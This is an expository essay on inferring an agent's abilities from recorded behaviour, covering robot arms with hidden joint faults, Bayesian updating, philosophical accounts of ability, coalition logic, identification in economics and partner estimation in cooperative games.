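# Identifying what an agent can do from what it did

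## The problem and its terms

Capability inference means working out what an agent can do from a record of what it did. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robotics case that contains most of what makes the problem hard. Two robot arms grip opposite ends of a rigid beam and have to carry it together to a goal. One arm is healthy, and the other has a damaged joint that turns more slowly than it should or cannot reach part of its normal range. A third robot watches the pair carry the beam several times with no obstacles. It knows the goal each time and sees both arms move, but it has no information about the damage. It then replaces the healthy arm and works with the damaged one, which still has the same fault. Obstacles now block the direct path, so the new pair needs a route that the third robot has never watched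 the damaged arm take.

Ye and colleagues simulated the arms, modelling them on the UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints. They imposed the faults themselves, so they could compare any guess about a fault with the truth. On real machines, such faults come from wear or a failing actuator (the motor that drives a joint), and a robot's partners may not know about them.

Suppose the damaged arm never bends its third joint below a certain angle in any of the recordings. It may be unable to, or moving the beam may never have required it. The recordings contain only the movements the arm made, so we can't tell which is true from them alone.

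The healthy arm adds a second difficulty because it holds the other end of the beam. When the damaged arm is slow or cannot reach, the healthy arm can change its own movement so that the beam still travels more or less as intended. This adjustment is called compensation. An observer who looks only at the beam then sees an ordinary delivery, and one who looks only at the damaged arm may also find nothing odd. But compensation may leave a trace of the fault in how the healthy arm moves, and Ye and colleagues build their method on that trace.

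Both difficulties can arise without beams or motors. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes a household robot that shares chores with a person it has just met. The person leaves a bulky object for the robot to carry, or keeps out of one part of the home. They may be dividing the work deliberately, or they may be unable to do that part of it. A person may also simply not want to do it.

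### Roles and terms

The *target agent* is the agent whose abilities are in question, here the damaged arm. The *teammate* is the agent that works with it during the recordings, here the healthy arm. The *observer* is whoever draws conclusions about the target agent, often to work with it later. Here the observer is the third robot, which also does the teammate's job after the exchange. Researchers have no settled names for these roles. Ye and colleagues call the target agent the "constrained agent", the teammate the "demonstrator" and the observer the "helper". One machine can also hold two roles from the start. The household robot of Tisnikar and colleagues is both the person's teammate and the observer that estimates what the person can do.

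A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it as the smallest set of variables that, together with everything the agents do from then on, determines how the system will develop. Once the state is known, how the system reached it doesn't matter. Which variables belong in the state depends on the purpose. A program that steers a car through a city may need only the car's position, orientation and velocity, while someone tuning a racing car also needs variables for the engine and suspension. In the beam case with fixed arms, Ye and colleagues describe the shared motion by two coordinates of the beam and its direction. When they put the arms on mobile bases, the state grows to 22 numbers, covering the beam, both bases and all twelve joints.

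An *action*, which engineers also call an input or a control, is what an agent chooses to do at one step. Each fixed arm chooses among 257 commands for how the beam should move next, and the two choices together determine the beam's actual motion. The same beam movement requires different joint movements from different starting postures, so a damaged arm may manage it from one posture and fail from another. A joint limit therefore rules out different beam movements for the target agent depending on its posture.

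A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over time. A *task* specifies where the trajectory must start, where it must end and what counts as doing it well. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) express this as an optimisation problem, in which the agent looks for the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies every constraint. Moving the goal or adding an obstacle along the way changes the task, even though the arms and the beam stay the same.

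A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory from one performance of a task, whether or not anyone meant it as a lesson. Chou and colleagues use the word more strictly, requiring that a demonstration satisfy all the constraints and that its cost exceed the lowest possible cost by no more than a stated fraction. Their definition includes a claim about how well the agent performs, which the broader definition leaves to a separate, explicit assumption.

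An agent's *capability* is what it is able to do, and both 2026 studies model it as a restriction on the actions or changes of state open to the agent. A *capability profile* is one complete hypothesis about what the agent can do. Each of the six joints of the fixed target arm may have a reduced top speed, or lose part of its range at the lower or the upper end, which makes 18 possible restrictions. Ye and colleagues consider 172 profiles: one with no restriction, 18 with one, and 153 with two. In one profile, the only restriction is that the third joint has lost the lower part of its range. In another, the first joint is also slow, and the observer has to tell the two profiles apart. Tisnikar and colleagues write a profile as a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each capability that could matter in the home or the kitchen.

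The last term is the *behaviour model*, an assumption about how agents choose among their available actions, given their goals and beliefs. The observer needs one because an arm that moved at random might leave a working joint unused, so its failure to use the joint would be poor evidence of damage. Ye and colleagues state that they cannot infer physical capability from arbitrary behaviour. They assume that both arms favour movements that help bring the beam to the goal, but do not always find the best one. Economists and psychologists call such agents boundedly rational.

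### Prior, likelihood and posterior

An observer who cannot be certain can still hold degrees of confidence and revise them as evidence comes in. The standard rule for revising them is Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the observer considers only two profiles. In the first, the target agent's third joint cannot bend below a certain angle, and in the second, the arm has no limit. Before watching anything, the observer uses its experience with arms of the same age to give the first profile a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8. These starting probabilities are called the *prior*.

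The observer then watches the arm carry the beam once, and the joint stays above the angle throughout. Under the first profile, the joint cannot bend past the angle, so the probability of this is 1. An arm without the limit has several good ways to carry the beam along this path, and only some of them bend the joint past the angle. Suppose the observer's behaviour model gives a probability of 0.6 that the joint of such an arm would also stay above the angle. A profile's *likelihood* is the probability of what the observer saw if that profile is true, so the likelihoods of the two profiles are 1 and 0.6.

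The probability of the first profile after the observation is its *posterior*. To get it, the observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides the product for the first profile by the sum of both:

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.2 / 0.68 ≈ 0.29

The observation raises the probability of a damaged joint from 20 to about 29 per cent. It is weak evidence of damage, because an undamaged arm would have behaved the same way more often than not.

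The same step is often quicker in odds. The prior odds of damage are 1 to 4, and the ratio of the likelihoods is 1 to 0.6, or 5 to 3. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 5 to 12, which is again a probability of about 0.29. For a second carry, this posterior becomes the prior. If the likelihoods are the same and the two carries are independent given the profile, the odds become 25 to 36 and the probability about 0.41. But if the joint goes below the angle even once, the first profile has a likelihood of zero, so its posterior is zero however high its prior was.

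The word "likelihood" can be confusing because in ordinary English it means probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the term unfortunate and gives an example of how much the two quantities can differ. About 57 per cent of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8 per cent of Americans of that age died that year. In the beam example, a damaged arm is certain to keep its joint above the angle, but an arm that keeps its joint above the angle has only a 0.29 probability of being damaged.

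The same entry points out that people who disagree about priors can often agree about likelihoods, because experiments and known frequencies can supply them. An observer of behaviour usually lacks such evidence. The 0.6 came from the behaviour model, and a colleague who expects undamaged arms to use the full range of their joints would choose a lower value and be far more confident of damage after watching the same carry.

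The rule also requires the calculation to use all the evidence one has newly learned, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states. An observer that has recorded both arms but reasons only from the target agent's movements leaves out the evidence from the other arm, which is where compensation would show in the beam case.

### Why an estimate of ability is useful

The third robot could learn to do what the healthy arm did, which is simpler than estimating anybody's abilities. The usual technique is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy (a rule that selects an action for each state) to reproduce the recorded actions. This can work well when the new situation resembles the recordings. When it doesn't, Gammelli and colleagues explain, small errors carry the robot into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where the policy has little training data and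 makes further errors. In their example, a robot learns to drive across a city by copying an expert's turns and fails at intersections where the expert never drove. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) adds that a robot which keeps checking its surroundings can correct some deviations, but this does not guarantee that its demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. Recovery may require a different skill rather than an adjustment to the next movement.

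In the beam case, the obstacles require different motions from the start, so copying can fail without small errors building up. The copying policy that Ye and colleagues trained for comparison completed some carries without obstacles but none of the new ones with obstacles. The usual remedy is to ask the expert for more demonstrations where the learner goes wrong. That isn't possible here, because the observer is already holding one end of the beam when it first encounters the new route.

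Unlike a copied movement, knowledge of a limit carries over to a new route. If the third joint cannot bend below a certain angle on the old route, it cannot do so on the new one either. An observer that knows this can plan movements that were never recorded and discard those that the target agent could not carry out. Chou and colleagues make a similar case for learning constraints that many tasks share, using the example of a car that must stay clear of an accident scene wherever it is going. Their example concerns the surroundings, whereas a damaged joint stays with the agent when it moves to a new place.

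Tisnikar and colleagues also contrast capabilities with preferences. Knowing what a partner likes helps predict which feasible course of action the partner will take, but most methods learn preferences that are specific to one task. Capabilities determine which courses of action are feasible, and one limitation on what a partner can do can explain the partner's behavior across many chores.

This advantage depends on the limit staying the same. Ye and colleagues hold the fault fixed between the recordings and the new task. Tisnikar and colleagues make the same assumption in their basic formulation, although they also test partners whose abilities change. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but a worn joint may well get worse between tasks, and an old estimate would then overstate what the agent can do.

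An error in the estimate causes problems in either direction. If the observer misses a real limit, it may plan a natural pose that its partner cannot reach, and the carry fails partway. If it infers a limit that does not exist, it may take the beam by an unnecessarily long route or fail to find an acceptable route where one exists. In the household case, this second error would lead the robot to keep taking over chores that the person could have done.

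## What it means that an agent could have done something

An observer can misjudge what an arm can do only if there is a fact about what it can do, and people mean several different things by "can". Suppose the observer wonders whether the damaged arm can raise its end of the beam by ten centimetres. The arm may succeed only with its elbow bent, in only eight attempts out of ten, or only while the other arm lifts too. The definition of ability determines both whether the arm can raise the beam and what evidence would settle the question.

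### Four formal definitions

The simplest definition is a list of the actions the agent can execute. In Ye and colleagues' easiest setting, two agents push on opposite ends of a rod in a plane. The healthy agent can push in any direction, but the target agent can push only within one continuous range of directions, which is 30, 45 or 65 degrees wide in the test cases. The observer has to identify this range from 2,665 candidates. On this definition, a single push at some angle proves that the angle lies within the range. In practice, Ye and colleagues relax this rule slightly so that one odd action cannot eliminate an otherwise plausible candidate.

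An arm with joint limits can take different actions in different postures, so the definition must let the set of available actions vary with posture. Location can matter in the same way, as when a person can do any chore downstairs but cannot climb to the upper floor. Ye and colleagues write this set as A(s, c), the actions available in state s to an agent with capability c. The observer infers the underlying limit c, such as the smallest angle the third joint can reach, and uses it to work out which actions are available in each posture. A failure in one posture is then also evidence about other postures, if the observer has a correct model of the arm's geometry.

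A third definition describes ability by the changes an agent can bring about, leaving out its movements. In *Capability Models and Their Applications in Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2015) define a capability as a start state and an end state, with the probability that the agent has some complete plan leading from one to the other. Both states may be partial descriptions, so "has coffee beans" to "has coffee" is a capability, although the plan may also need water and may leave the kitchen dirty. The definition suits observers who see very little. In the paper's main example, a manager knows only how many parcels each delivery worker has delivered, which is enough to estimate the chance that a worker can deliver a parcel but not to learn how.

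This definition concerns whether a plan exists, but Zhang and colleagues estimate the number from what happened in recorded executions. A person who owns coffee beans but nearly always drinks tea would produce few records that end in coffee, so the estimate would be low. This problem doesn't arise for the delivery workers because the manager assigns them the parcels, so the records consist of attempts.

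Ability can also be a probability of success. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier robotics model by Lee and colleagues (2020) that represents a partner's capability as the chance that each action succeeds. A single success is then much weaker evidence of ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not repeat it. That throw is enough to show that hitting the bull belongs on a list of actions the player can execute, but it barely raises an estimate of the player's success rate.

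Suppose the arm tries ten times to raise its end of the beam, always with its elbow bent, and succeeds eight times. The conclusion depends on the definition:

| Definition of ability | What the observer infers | What the ten attempts show |
|---|---|---|
| Executable actions | A list of actions | Raising the end is on the list, and the two failures need some other explanation |
| Limit that depends on posture | A limit, and the actions it leaves in each posture | The arm can raise its end with the elbow bent; a straight elbow remains open |
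| Achievable changes of state | Which end states the agent can reach from which starting states | The arm can get its end from low to high, by whatever movements |
| Probability of success | A success rate for each action | A rate of about 0.75 |

The last figure assumes an observer who initially treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives an average estimate of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75, a little below the observed 0.8 because the initial assumption still affects the estimate after only ten attempts.

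### Not doing and not being able

The arm in this example tried the action, but a record of ordinary behaviour also leaves out many actions that the agent never attempted, for reasons unrelated to ability.

Suppose a person never carries the laundry basket upstairs. She may dislike the job, or she may have left it to someone else for so long that she no longer thinks about it. She may not know that the drying room is upstairs. She may be saving her strength for the garden, or someone may have stacked boxes on the stairs. Or her knee may not bear the weight. These explanations involve preference, habit, knowledge, effort, opportunity and ability, and they lead to different predictions about the next chore. Moving the boxes would restore her opportunity, and a request might overcome the dislike or the habit, but neither would enable her to carry the basket if her knee couldn't bear the weight.

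The economist Amartya Sen built an account of well-being on a related distinction. He calls the things a person does and is their *functionings*, and the combinations of functionings they could achieve their *capability*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of fasting and starving. Two people may be in the same nutritional state, but the one who is fasting has chosen not to eat. The fasting person's options are {eat, go without} and the starving person's are {go without}. Both go without, so a diary of their meals would look the same. Observing what a person did reveals one of their options, but not whether they had others.

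Sen's notion of capability is broader than the one the third robot needs. The starving person is physically able to eat but has no food. Sen counts this as a loss of capability because he is concerned with what people are effectively free to do. An observer who will meet the same person next week in a house full of food needs to separate the person's own limits from those of the surroundings.

### Would the agent succeed if it tried?

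One way to set preference and habit aside is to imagine that the agent tries. Philosophers call the resulting definition the conditional analysis. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) examines, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. This definition is right for many everyday actions. It also suits robots, because an engineer can take "tries" to mean that the robot's controller sends the command.

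The best-known counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer. Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to the red balls, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, so the conditional is true of him. But he cannot bring himself to choose one, and in that sense he is unable to take one. Someone can therefore lack an ability even if they would succeed if they tried.

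A defender can reply that the analysis covers only non-psychological ability. That may be adequate for an arm with a worn joint. It is less adequate for a household robot working with a person, because the person's unshakeable aversion limits the plans they can carry out together just as a bad shoulder would. Lehrer's man falls on the border that Tisnikar and colleagues draw between preference and capability. For planning, the observer mainly needs to know whether the aversion will persist into the next task.

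A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a counterexample in the other direction. She presumably had the ability to sink it, but she tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried.

Defenders of the conditional analysis usually distinguish *specific* from *general* ability. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, since nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. Defenders can then say that the analysis defines specific ability, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that one putt but kept the general ability to sink putts like it.

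An observer sees what the agent managed on some occasions and wants to know what it will manage on others. In the beam example, the useful kind of general ability is close to what the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls a *narrow* ability, which an agent has because of its internal make-up, so an exact physical copy would have it too. A faulty joint reduces the arm's narrow abilities, while an obstacle leaves them intact but may take away the specific ability to move the beam straight ahead.

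One proposed repair treats an ability as a disposition to act when trying, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Romy Jaster later proposed that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to act. By this definition, the golfer has the ability but the darts player does not. Jaster's definition is the closest of these to the success rates that roboticists estimate, though someone still has to decide which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

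Mandelkern and colleagues (2017) changed the conditional itself. On their account, an agent can do something if there is some practically available action such that, if the agent tried that action, it would do the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves "practically available" unexplained, and availability is itself a kind of ability. The objection is serious for a philosopher who wants to define ability from scratch. It matters much less to an observer with a list of capability profiles, because each profile already states which actions are available and the observer only has to find out which profile is true. With a required reliability p added, the definition becomes:

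An agent with capability c can bring about X from state s if some action in A(s, c) leads to X with probability at least p.

Only c is unknown to the observer. The other terms are part of the question, so two observers who choose different values for s or p can disagree about whether an arm "can lift" even when they agree about the arm itself.

### Ability among several agents

The definition so far ignores other agents' actions, but in joint work the result depends on them. If one agent can bring about one state and a second agent can bring about another, we cannot work out from their separate abilities what happens when both act at once. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) starts from this problem and attaches a game to every state in its models. Each agent picks an action, and the actions together determine the next state.

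In these models a coalition, which may be a single agent, is *effective* for a set of outcomes X if it can guarantee that the outcome lies in X. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, calls this alpha-effectivity, a term from social choice theory. It also explains a puzzle Kenny raised about a pack of cards. He can draw a card that is red or black on request, but he cannot draw a red card on request or a black card on request, because he is effective for the set {red, black} but for neither colour alone.

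Voting gives an example with several agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome, where France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could force or block a decision alone, since the others held at least 13 votes. France, Germany and Italy together had exactly 12, so they could pass a proposal even if the other three countries opposed it.

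A guarantee is a demanding standard for a robot with a partner. Suppose two arms are carrying a beam towards a post. The beam clears the post if both arms steer to the same side and hits it otherwise.

| | Teammate steers left | Teammate steers right |
|---|---|---|
| **Target agent steers left** | Beam passes | Beam hits the post |
| **Target agent steers right** | Beam hits the post | Beam passes |

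The target agent cannot guarantee that the beam passes, because the teammate may always steer the other way. But once the teammate has settled on a side, the target agent can match it. If a stands for the target agent's action and b for the teammate's, the two claims are:

- Whatever the teammate does: there is an a such that, for every b, the beam passes. This is false.
- Once the teammate's action is known: for every b, there is an a such that the beam passes. This is true.

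If a fault stops the target agent from steering right, the bottom row is removed. The beam still passes if the teammate steers left, but if the teammate steers right, it cannot pass whatever the target agent does. The target agent can now get the beam past the post only with a cooperative teammate. Formally, the beam passes for some a and b, but there are choices of b for which no a works.

The third robot will take the teammate's place and choose b itself, so it needs to know what the damaged arm can do in combination with each b it might choose. Considering only what the arm can guarantee against any partner would understate what the arm can do.

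In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, both agents choose at the same moment, so the target agent cannot wait to see which way its teammate steers. In the behaviour model, each agent weighs its actions by how well they would turn out on average, given what the other is likely to do. Two working arms can therefore hit the post because one guessed wrong, and an observer who took every collision as a sign of inability would find faults that do not exist.

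Standard coalition logic also assumes that if two separate groups each have an action available, they can perform both together. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops this assumption, along with the assumptions that every group always has some action available and that the actions of all agents together determine a single outcome. One reason to drop the first assumption is that when two arms grip a rigid beam, either hand could move outwards if the other followed, but both cannot move outwards at once without stretching the beam. This conflict does not arise for the fixed arms of Ye and colleagues, because each arm's command specifies the motion of the beam, not of its own hand.

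### Where the definitions disagree

Two arms can together lift a beam that is too heavy for either one, but neither arm alone can guarantee that the beam goes up. Each can guarantee only that it stays down, by not lifting. If ability means what an agent can guarantee alone, a healthy arm and a broken one both lack the ability to lift this beam, so an observer has no difference in ability to identify. They differ only when the teammate lifts too, because the healthy arm then raises its end and the broken one does not. For jointly held objects, a useful capability profile has to describe what the agent can contribute while its partner does its share.

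The definitions also disagree about a movement that the arm can make in only one posture. Suppose the arm can raise its end of the beam only with its elbow bent, and its elbow is now straight. Raising the end is not among the actions it can execute in this state. But if it can bend the elbow first, a plan exists that gets the beam from low to high, so it has the capability under Zhang and colleagues' definition. While gripping a rigid beam, the arm may be unable to bend its elbow unless the teammate also moves, and an obstacle may leave no room for either of them to do so. The joint limit is the same in all these cases, but the achievable changes of state depend on the teammate and the available room. The joint limit is therefore better to carry over to a new task, although its consequences have to be worked out again each time.

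An agent's knowledge also complicates the question of what she can do. Many philosophers would say that a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope still knows how to ski, since he can teach others, though some reply that he also keeps the ability in a general sense. The reverse case, in which someone may be able to do something without knowing how, matters more to an observer. Suppose a person does not know that a cupboard door springs open when pressed. If she tried to open it, she would pull at the edge and fail, so on the conditional analysis she cannot open it. Yet she can press the door, and that would open it. On the account of Mandelkern and colleagues, whether she can open the cupboard depends on whether an action counts as practically available to someone who has no idea that it would help.

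Tisnikar and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the partner knows the true capabilities of both agents. This makes the inference much simpler, because the partner never skips a useful action just because it doesn't know what it can do. The assumption is easier to accept for a planning program than for a person in an unfamiliar kitchen. If she doesn't know how a cupboard's latch works, a robot that relied on the assumption might conclude that she can't open the cupboard, and keep opening it for her instead of telling her about the latch.

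## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent can do

Watching for longer may not tell the household robot whether a person can't open the cupboard or merely doesn't know about its latch, since she may leave the cupboard to the robot in either case. The general argument has four premises:

1. At each step, a demonstration records one choice from the options open to the agent.
2. That choice depends on the options, and also on the agent's goals, its beliefs and its way of choosing.
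3. If the record leaves an option unused, several combinations of options, goals, beliefs and ways of choosing predict the record equally well, and they disagree about whether the agent could have used that option.
4. Data cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same data.

If these are all true, behaviour alone, without assumptions about the agent's goals, beliefs or way of choosing, does not settle what the agent can do. With such assumptions an observer can often conclude much more, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions.

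### A case with two options

Suppose an agent can do only A, or can do either A or B. It prefers either A or B, and it always does the available option it prefers. An observer considers the four combinations of ability and preference equally likely, and then sees the agent do A.

| The agent can do | It prefers | So it does | Prior | Posterior after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | A | A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
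| Only A | B | A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A or B | A | A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A or B | B | B | 1/4 | 0 |

Three of the four combinations remain possible. B is impossible in two of them, so the probability that the agent could not have done B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The probability stays at 2/3 however often the agent does A, because under all three remaining combinations it was certain to do A every time. In the earlier beam example, a second carry did raise the probability of damage, but only because the calculation gave an undamaged arm an independent 40 per cent chance of bending its joint past the angle on each carry. If undamaged arms differ in a fixed habit, so that 60 per cent of them never bend the joint that far on this task, the second carry adds no evidence to the first. An observer who treats repeated behaviour as independent evidence can become very confident of a limit that doesn't exist.

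The figure of 2/3 also depends on the observer's assumptions about preferences. If q is the prior probability that the agent prefers B, and preference and ability are independent, the posterior probability that B was impossible is 1 / (2 − q). An observer who starts out 90 per cent sure that the agent prefers B ends up 91 per cent sure that B was impossible, while one who starts at 10 per cent ends up 53 per cent sure. Both observers saw the same behaviour and started with the same beliefs about the agent's abilities, and seeing the agent do A again will not bring them closer together.

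### Beliefs and ways of choosing

Unlike the two-option agent, real agents have false beliefs and make bad choices, which gives an observer more ways to explain an unused option. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied this with simulated walkers looking for lunch on a small street map. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One walker takes a long route to the cafe instead of a shorter one that passes a donut store.

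She may be taking the long way round because she expects to give in to temptation if she goes near the donuts. Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which sharply reduces the value of a reward after even a short delay. If a delay of d days divides a reward's value by 1 + d, then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. A month ahead, the order reverses, because $100 after 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 after 31 days is worth about 3.4. Someone who chooses this way can sincerely plan to eat at the cafe and still give in when she is close to the donuts.

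Or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed, and settled for the cafe when she got there. If she did know, her liking for noodles didn't affect her route, so we can't infer it from her route. She may also have chosen badly. Evans and colleagues allow for this by making the probability of each action proportional to e^(α × expected utility). At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows her choices get closer to optimal.

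When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes, the answers mostly fell into the same categories of false beliefs, preferences and temptation. In a further test, a walker chose the donut store twice and the cafe once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also thought so. The margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is possible and the result is weak evidence that people generally infer a preference for the cafe. It still suggests that many people don't simply count choices when they judge what someone wants.

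Every walker in this study could reach every restaurant, so the inferences are about preferences, beliefs and biases, not ability. If ability also varied, a walker might take the long route because the short one has steps she can't climb. Her path would look the same if she were avoiding the short route because she feared donuts.

### What more data could settle

Economists have faced the same problem. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in economics, credits Philip Wright with the first clear statement of the textbook case, supply and demand, in 1915. Supply and demand together determine the price and quantity recorded in each sale of pig iron. Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve was actually the supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. Similarly, an agent's ability and preferences together determine the actions we record.

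The dictionary article *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines two hypotheses as *observationally equivalent* if every possible dataset has the same probability under both. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value under any two observationally equivalent hypotheses. Unlimited data of the given kind would then determine its value.

A simple example is a measurement whose average is the difference between two unknown numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. Suppose the average is −4. The numbers could be 1 and 5, 10 and 14, or infinitely many other pairs, so only the difference is identifiable. An outside assumption can make the numbers identifiable too. If we assume that μ₂ is three times μ₁, they must be 2 and 6.

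In the two-option case, observing that an agent did A rules out only the possibility that it can do B and prefers B. It doesn't show whether the agent can do B. Observing B would have shown that it can, because only an agent that can do B and prefers it would do B. Identification can therefore depend on which hypothesis is true. The observer doesn't know this in advance, so, as Lewbel explains, a proof of identification normally has to cover every value that might be the true one.

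A quantity is *partially identified* when the data exclude some of its possible values but leave more than one. Here, the pair of ability and preference is partially identified because the record excludes one of the four combinations. Ability alone is not, since "only A" and "A or B" both remain possible. The probability of "only A" still rose from 1/2 to 2/3, because the record ruled out one of the two ways an agent with both options might behave. The prior over preferences determined how much this lowered the probability that the agent had both options.

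An exact posterior probability does not show that the data have settled a question. Dufour and Hsiao point out that a Bayesian who starts with a proper prior always obtains a proper posterior, whether or not the quantity is identifiable. If two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to every possible observation, no amount of data changes the observer's odds between them.

### Too little data is a different problem

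Suppose an arm with a limited joint never bends it below a certain angle, while an undamaged arm bends it that far in one carry out of a hundred, independently each time. The observer starts with even odds that the joint is limited. After ten carries without such a bend, the probability of a limit is about 0.53. After 100 it is 0.73, and after 500 it is more than 0.99. The limit is identifiable, although ten carries provide very little evidence. If undamaged arms never bend the joint that far on this task, the probability stays at 0.5 after any number of carries, and only a different task or another kind of evidence could change it.

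The two situations look almost alike from ten recordings, but more of the same recordings would solve only the first problem. They would not help with the second, which needs a different remedy.

Statisticians use the term *weak identification* for some cases near this border. In econometrics, as Lewbel explains, a weakly identified quantity is identifiable, but the available data contain so little information about it that the usual formulas misstate how precise an estimate is. A large standard error alone doesn't make a quantity weakly identified, because an accurate standard error still shows how imprecise the estimate is. A quantity that is weakly identified with 100 observations may be strongly identified with 1,000.

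Clifton's 2021 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, uses the term more loosely for the general difficulty of telling models apart with finite data. It then focuses on the extreme case, in which no amount of data would help. Clifton is interested in how mistaken beliefs about another agent can lead to conflict, and the post's example comes from bargaining.

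In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a Responder a share s of a pot of money. If the Responder accepts, they divide the pot accordingly, and if the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse small shares. They may dislike unfairness for its own sake, or they may want a reputation for refusing so that others will offer more next time. Clifton gives the dislike a size F and the expected future gain a size I, and lets both apply only to offers below 0.4 of the pot. For those offers:

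- Accepting is worth s − F.
- Refusing is worth I.

The Responder accepts when s is greater than F + I. Suppose one model has F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and another has F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. The sum is 0.2 in both, so they predict the same answer to every offer, and the Proposer cannot tell which is right however many games it watches.

Now the Proposer plays one game with this Responder, and both know that they will never meet again. Reputation no longer matters, so the Responder accepts any share above F, which is 0.15 under the fairness model and 0.05 under the reputation model. Suppose the Proposer gives the reputation model a probability of 0.9. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the Proposer with about 0.95 of the pot if the Responder accepts, so the Proposer's expected share is about 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An offer just above 0.15 would be accepted under both models but leaves the Proposer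 with only about 0.85. The Proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and if the fairness model is true, the Responder refuses and both get nothing.

Clifton admits choosing a prior that leads to a bad result. The Proposer makes this mistake only if it assigns the wrong model a prior probability above about 0.895, and it would make the safe offer at even odds. But observing the earlier games can't correct the prior, however unusual it is.

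The two models were interchangeable until the game changed, and the same can happen with the two hypotheses about the third robot in the beam case. On an open floor, it may not matter whether the robot avoids a posture out of habit or because its damaged arm cannot reach it, since both hypotheses predict the same carry. If an obstacle forces the arm into that posture, the habit hypothesis predicts a successful carry and the other predicts a failure. Hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in the recorded tasks can therefore make different predictions about the task the observer cares about.

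Clifton gives two reasons why the problem is worse when agents respond to one another. First, there is more to model, because each agent may be reasoning about what the others think of it. Second, an agent may deliberately act in a way that hides private information. For example, a Responder may refuse a small share to look tough, but someone who really hates unfairness would refuse it too. Abilities can also be private information. A housemate who doesn't want to carry the laundry may act exactly as if her knee were bad.

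### Behaviour sets a lower bound

Whatever an agent did, it was able to do in the circumstances, so its behaviour sets a lower bound on its ability. It sets no upper bound unless the observer assumes something about why the agent left its other options unused. For example, a housemate who carries a basket shows that she can, but if she leaves it, her knee may be unable to bear the weight or she may be pretending that it is.

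If D(s) is the set of actions that the observer has seen in state s, and A(s, c) is again the set available there to an agent with capability c, then:

D(s) ⊆ A(s, c)

An agent's behaviour is consistent with any set of available actions that includes the ones it took. If an arm has used ten of its 257 commands in one posture, and each of the other 247 may or may not be available, then 2²⁴⁷ sets are possible. Ye and colleagues have only 172 profiles to consider because they assume a few known types of fault, and that assumption does not come from the recordings.

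An observed success is not always a reliable lower bound on what an agent can do, because the agent may have been lucky, a teammate may have helped, or one of the agent's joints may have worn since the recording.

Mental ability has the same asymmetry. In *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Jin, Hong and colleagues (2023) study teams whose members differ in how well they can plan. Their main example is look-ahead, the number of moves ahead a player considers. A player who can search 20 moves ahead can also work out what a player who searches two moves ahead would do, but the two-move player can't work out what the 20-move player would do. The capabilities form an order, and a player can use any method of play from its own level or a lower one.

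An able player could therefore imitate a weak one indefinitely. But in Jin and colleagues' games, the players have no reason to, because they share rewards and each plays as well as it can. Under that assumption, weak play is evidence of weak ability. In one test game, two players take turns moving a single figure, which is separated from a field of coins by a strip of fire. Each step into the fire loses 2 points and each coin earns 100. Two experts, who search 20 moves ahead, cross the fire and score 1,490. Two novices, who search two moves ahead, don't look far enough to see that the coins outweigh the penalty, so they stay where they are and score 0.

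A mixed team does worse than either. The expert moves the figure into the fire, the novice moves it back out, and they repeat this for the whole game and score −20. An expert that estimates its partner's ability loses only 2 points, because after one such exchange it concludes that the novice cannot see past the fire and stops trying to cross.

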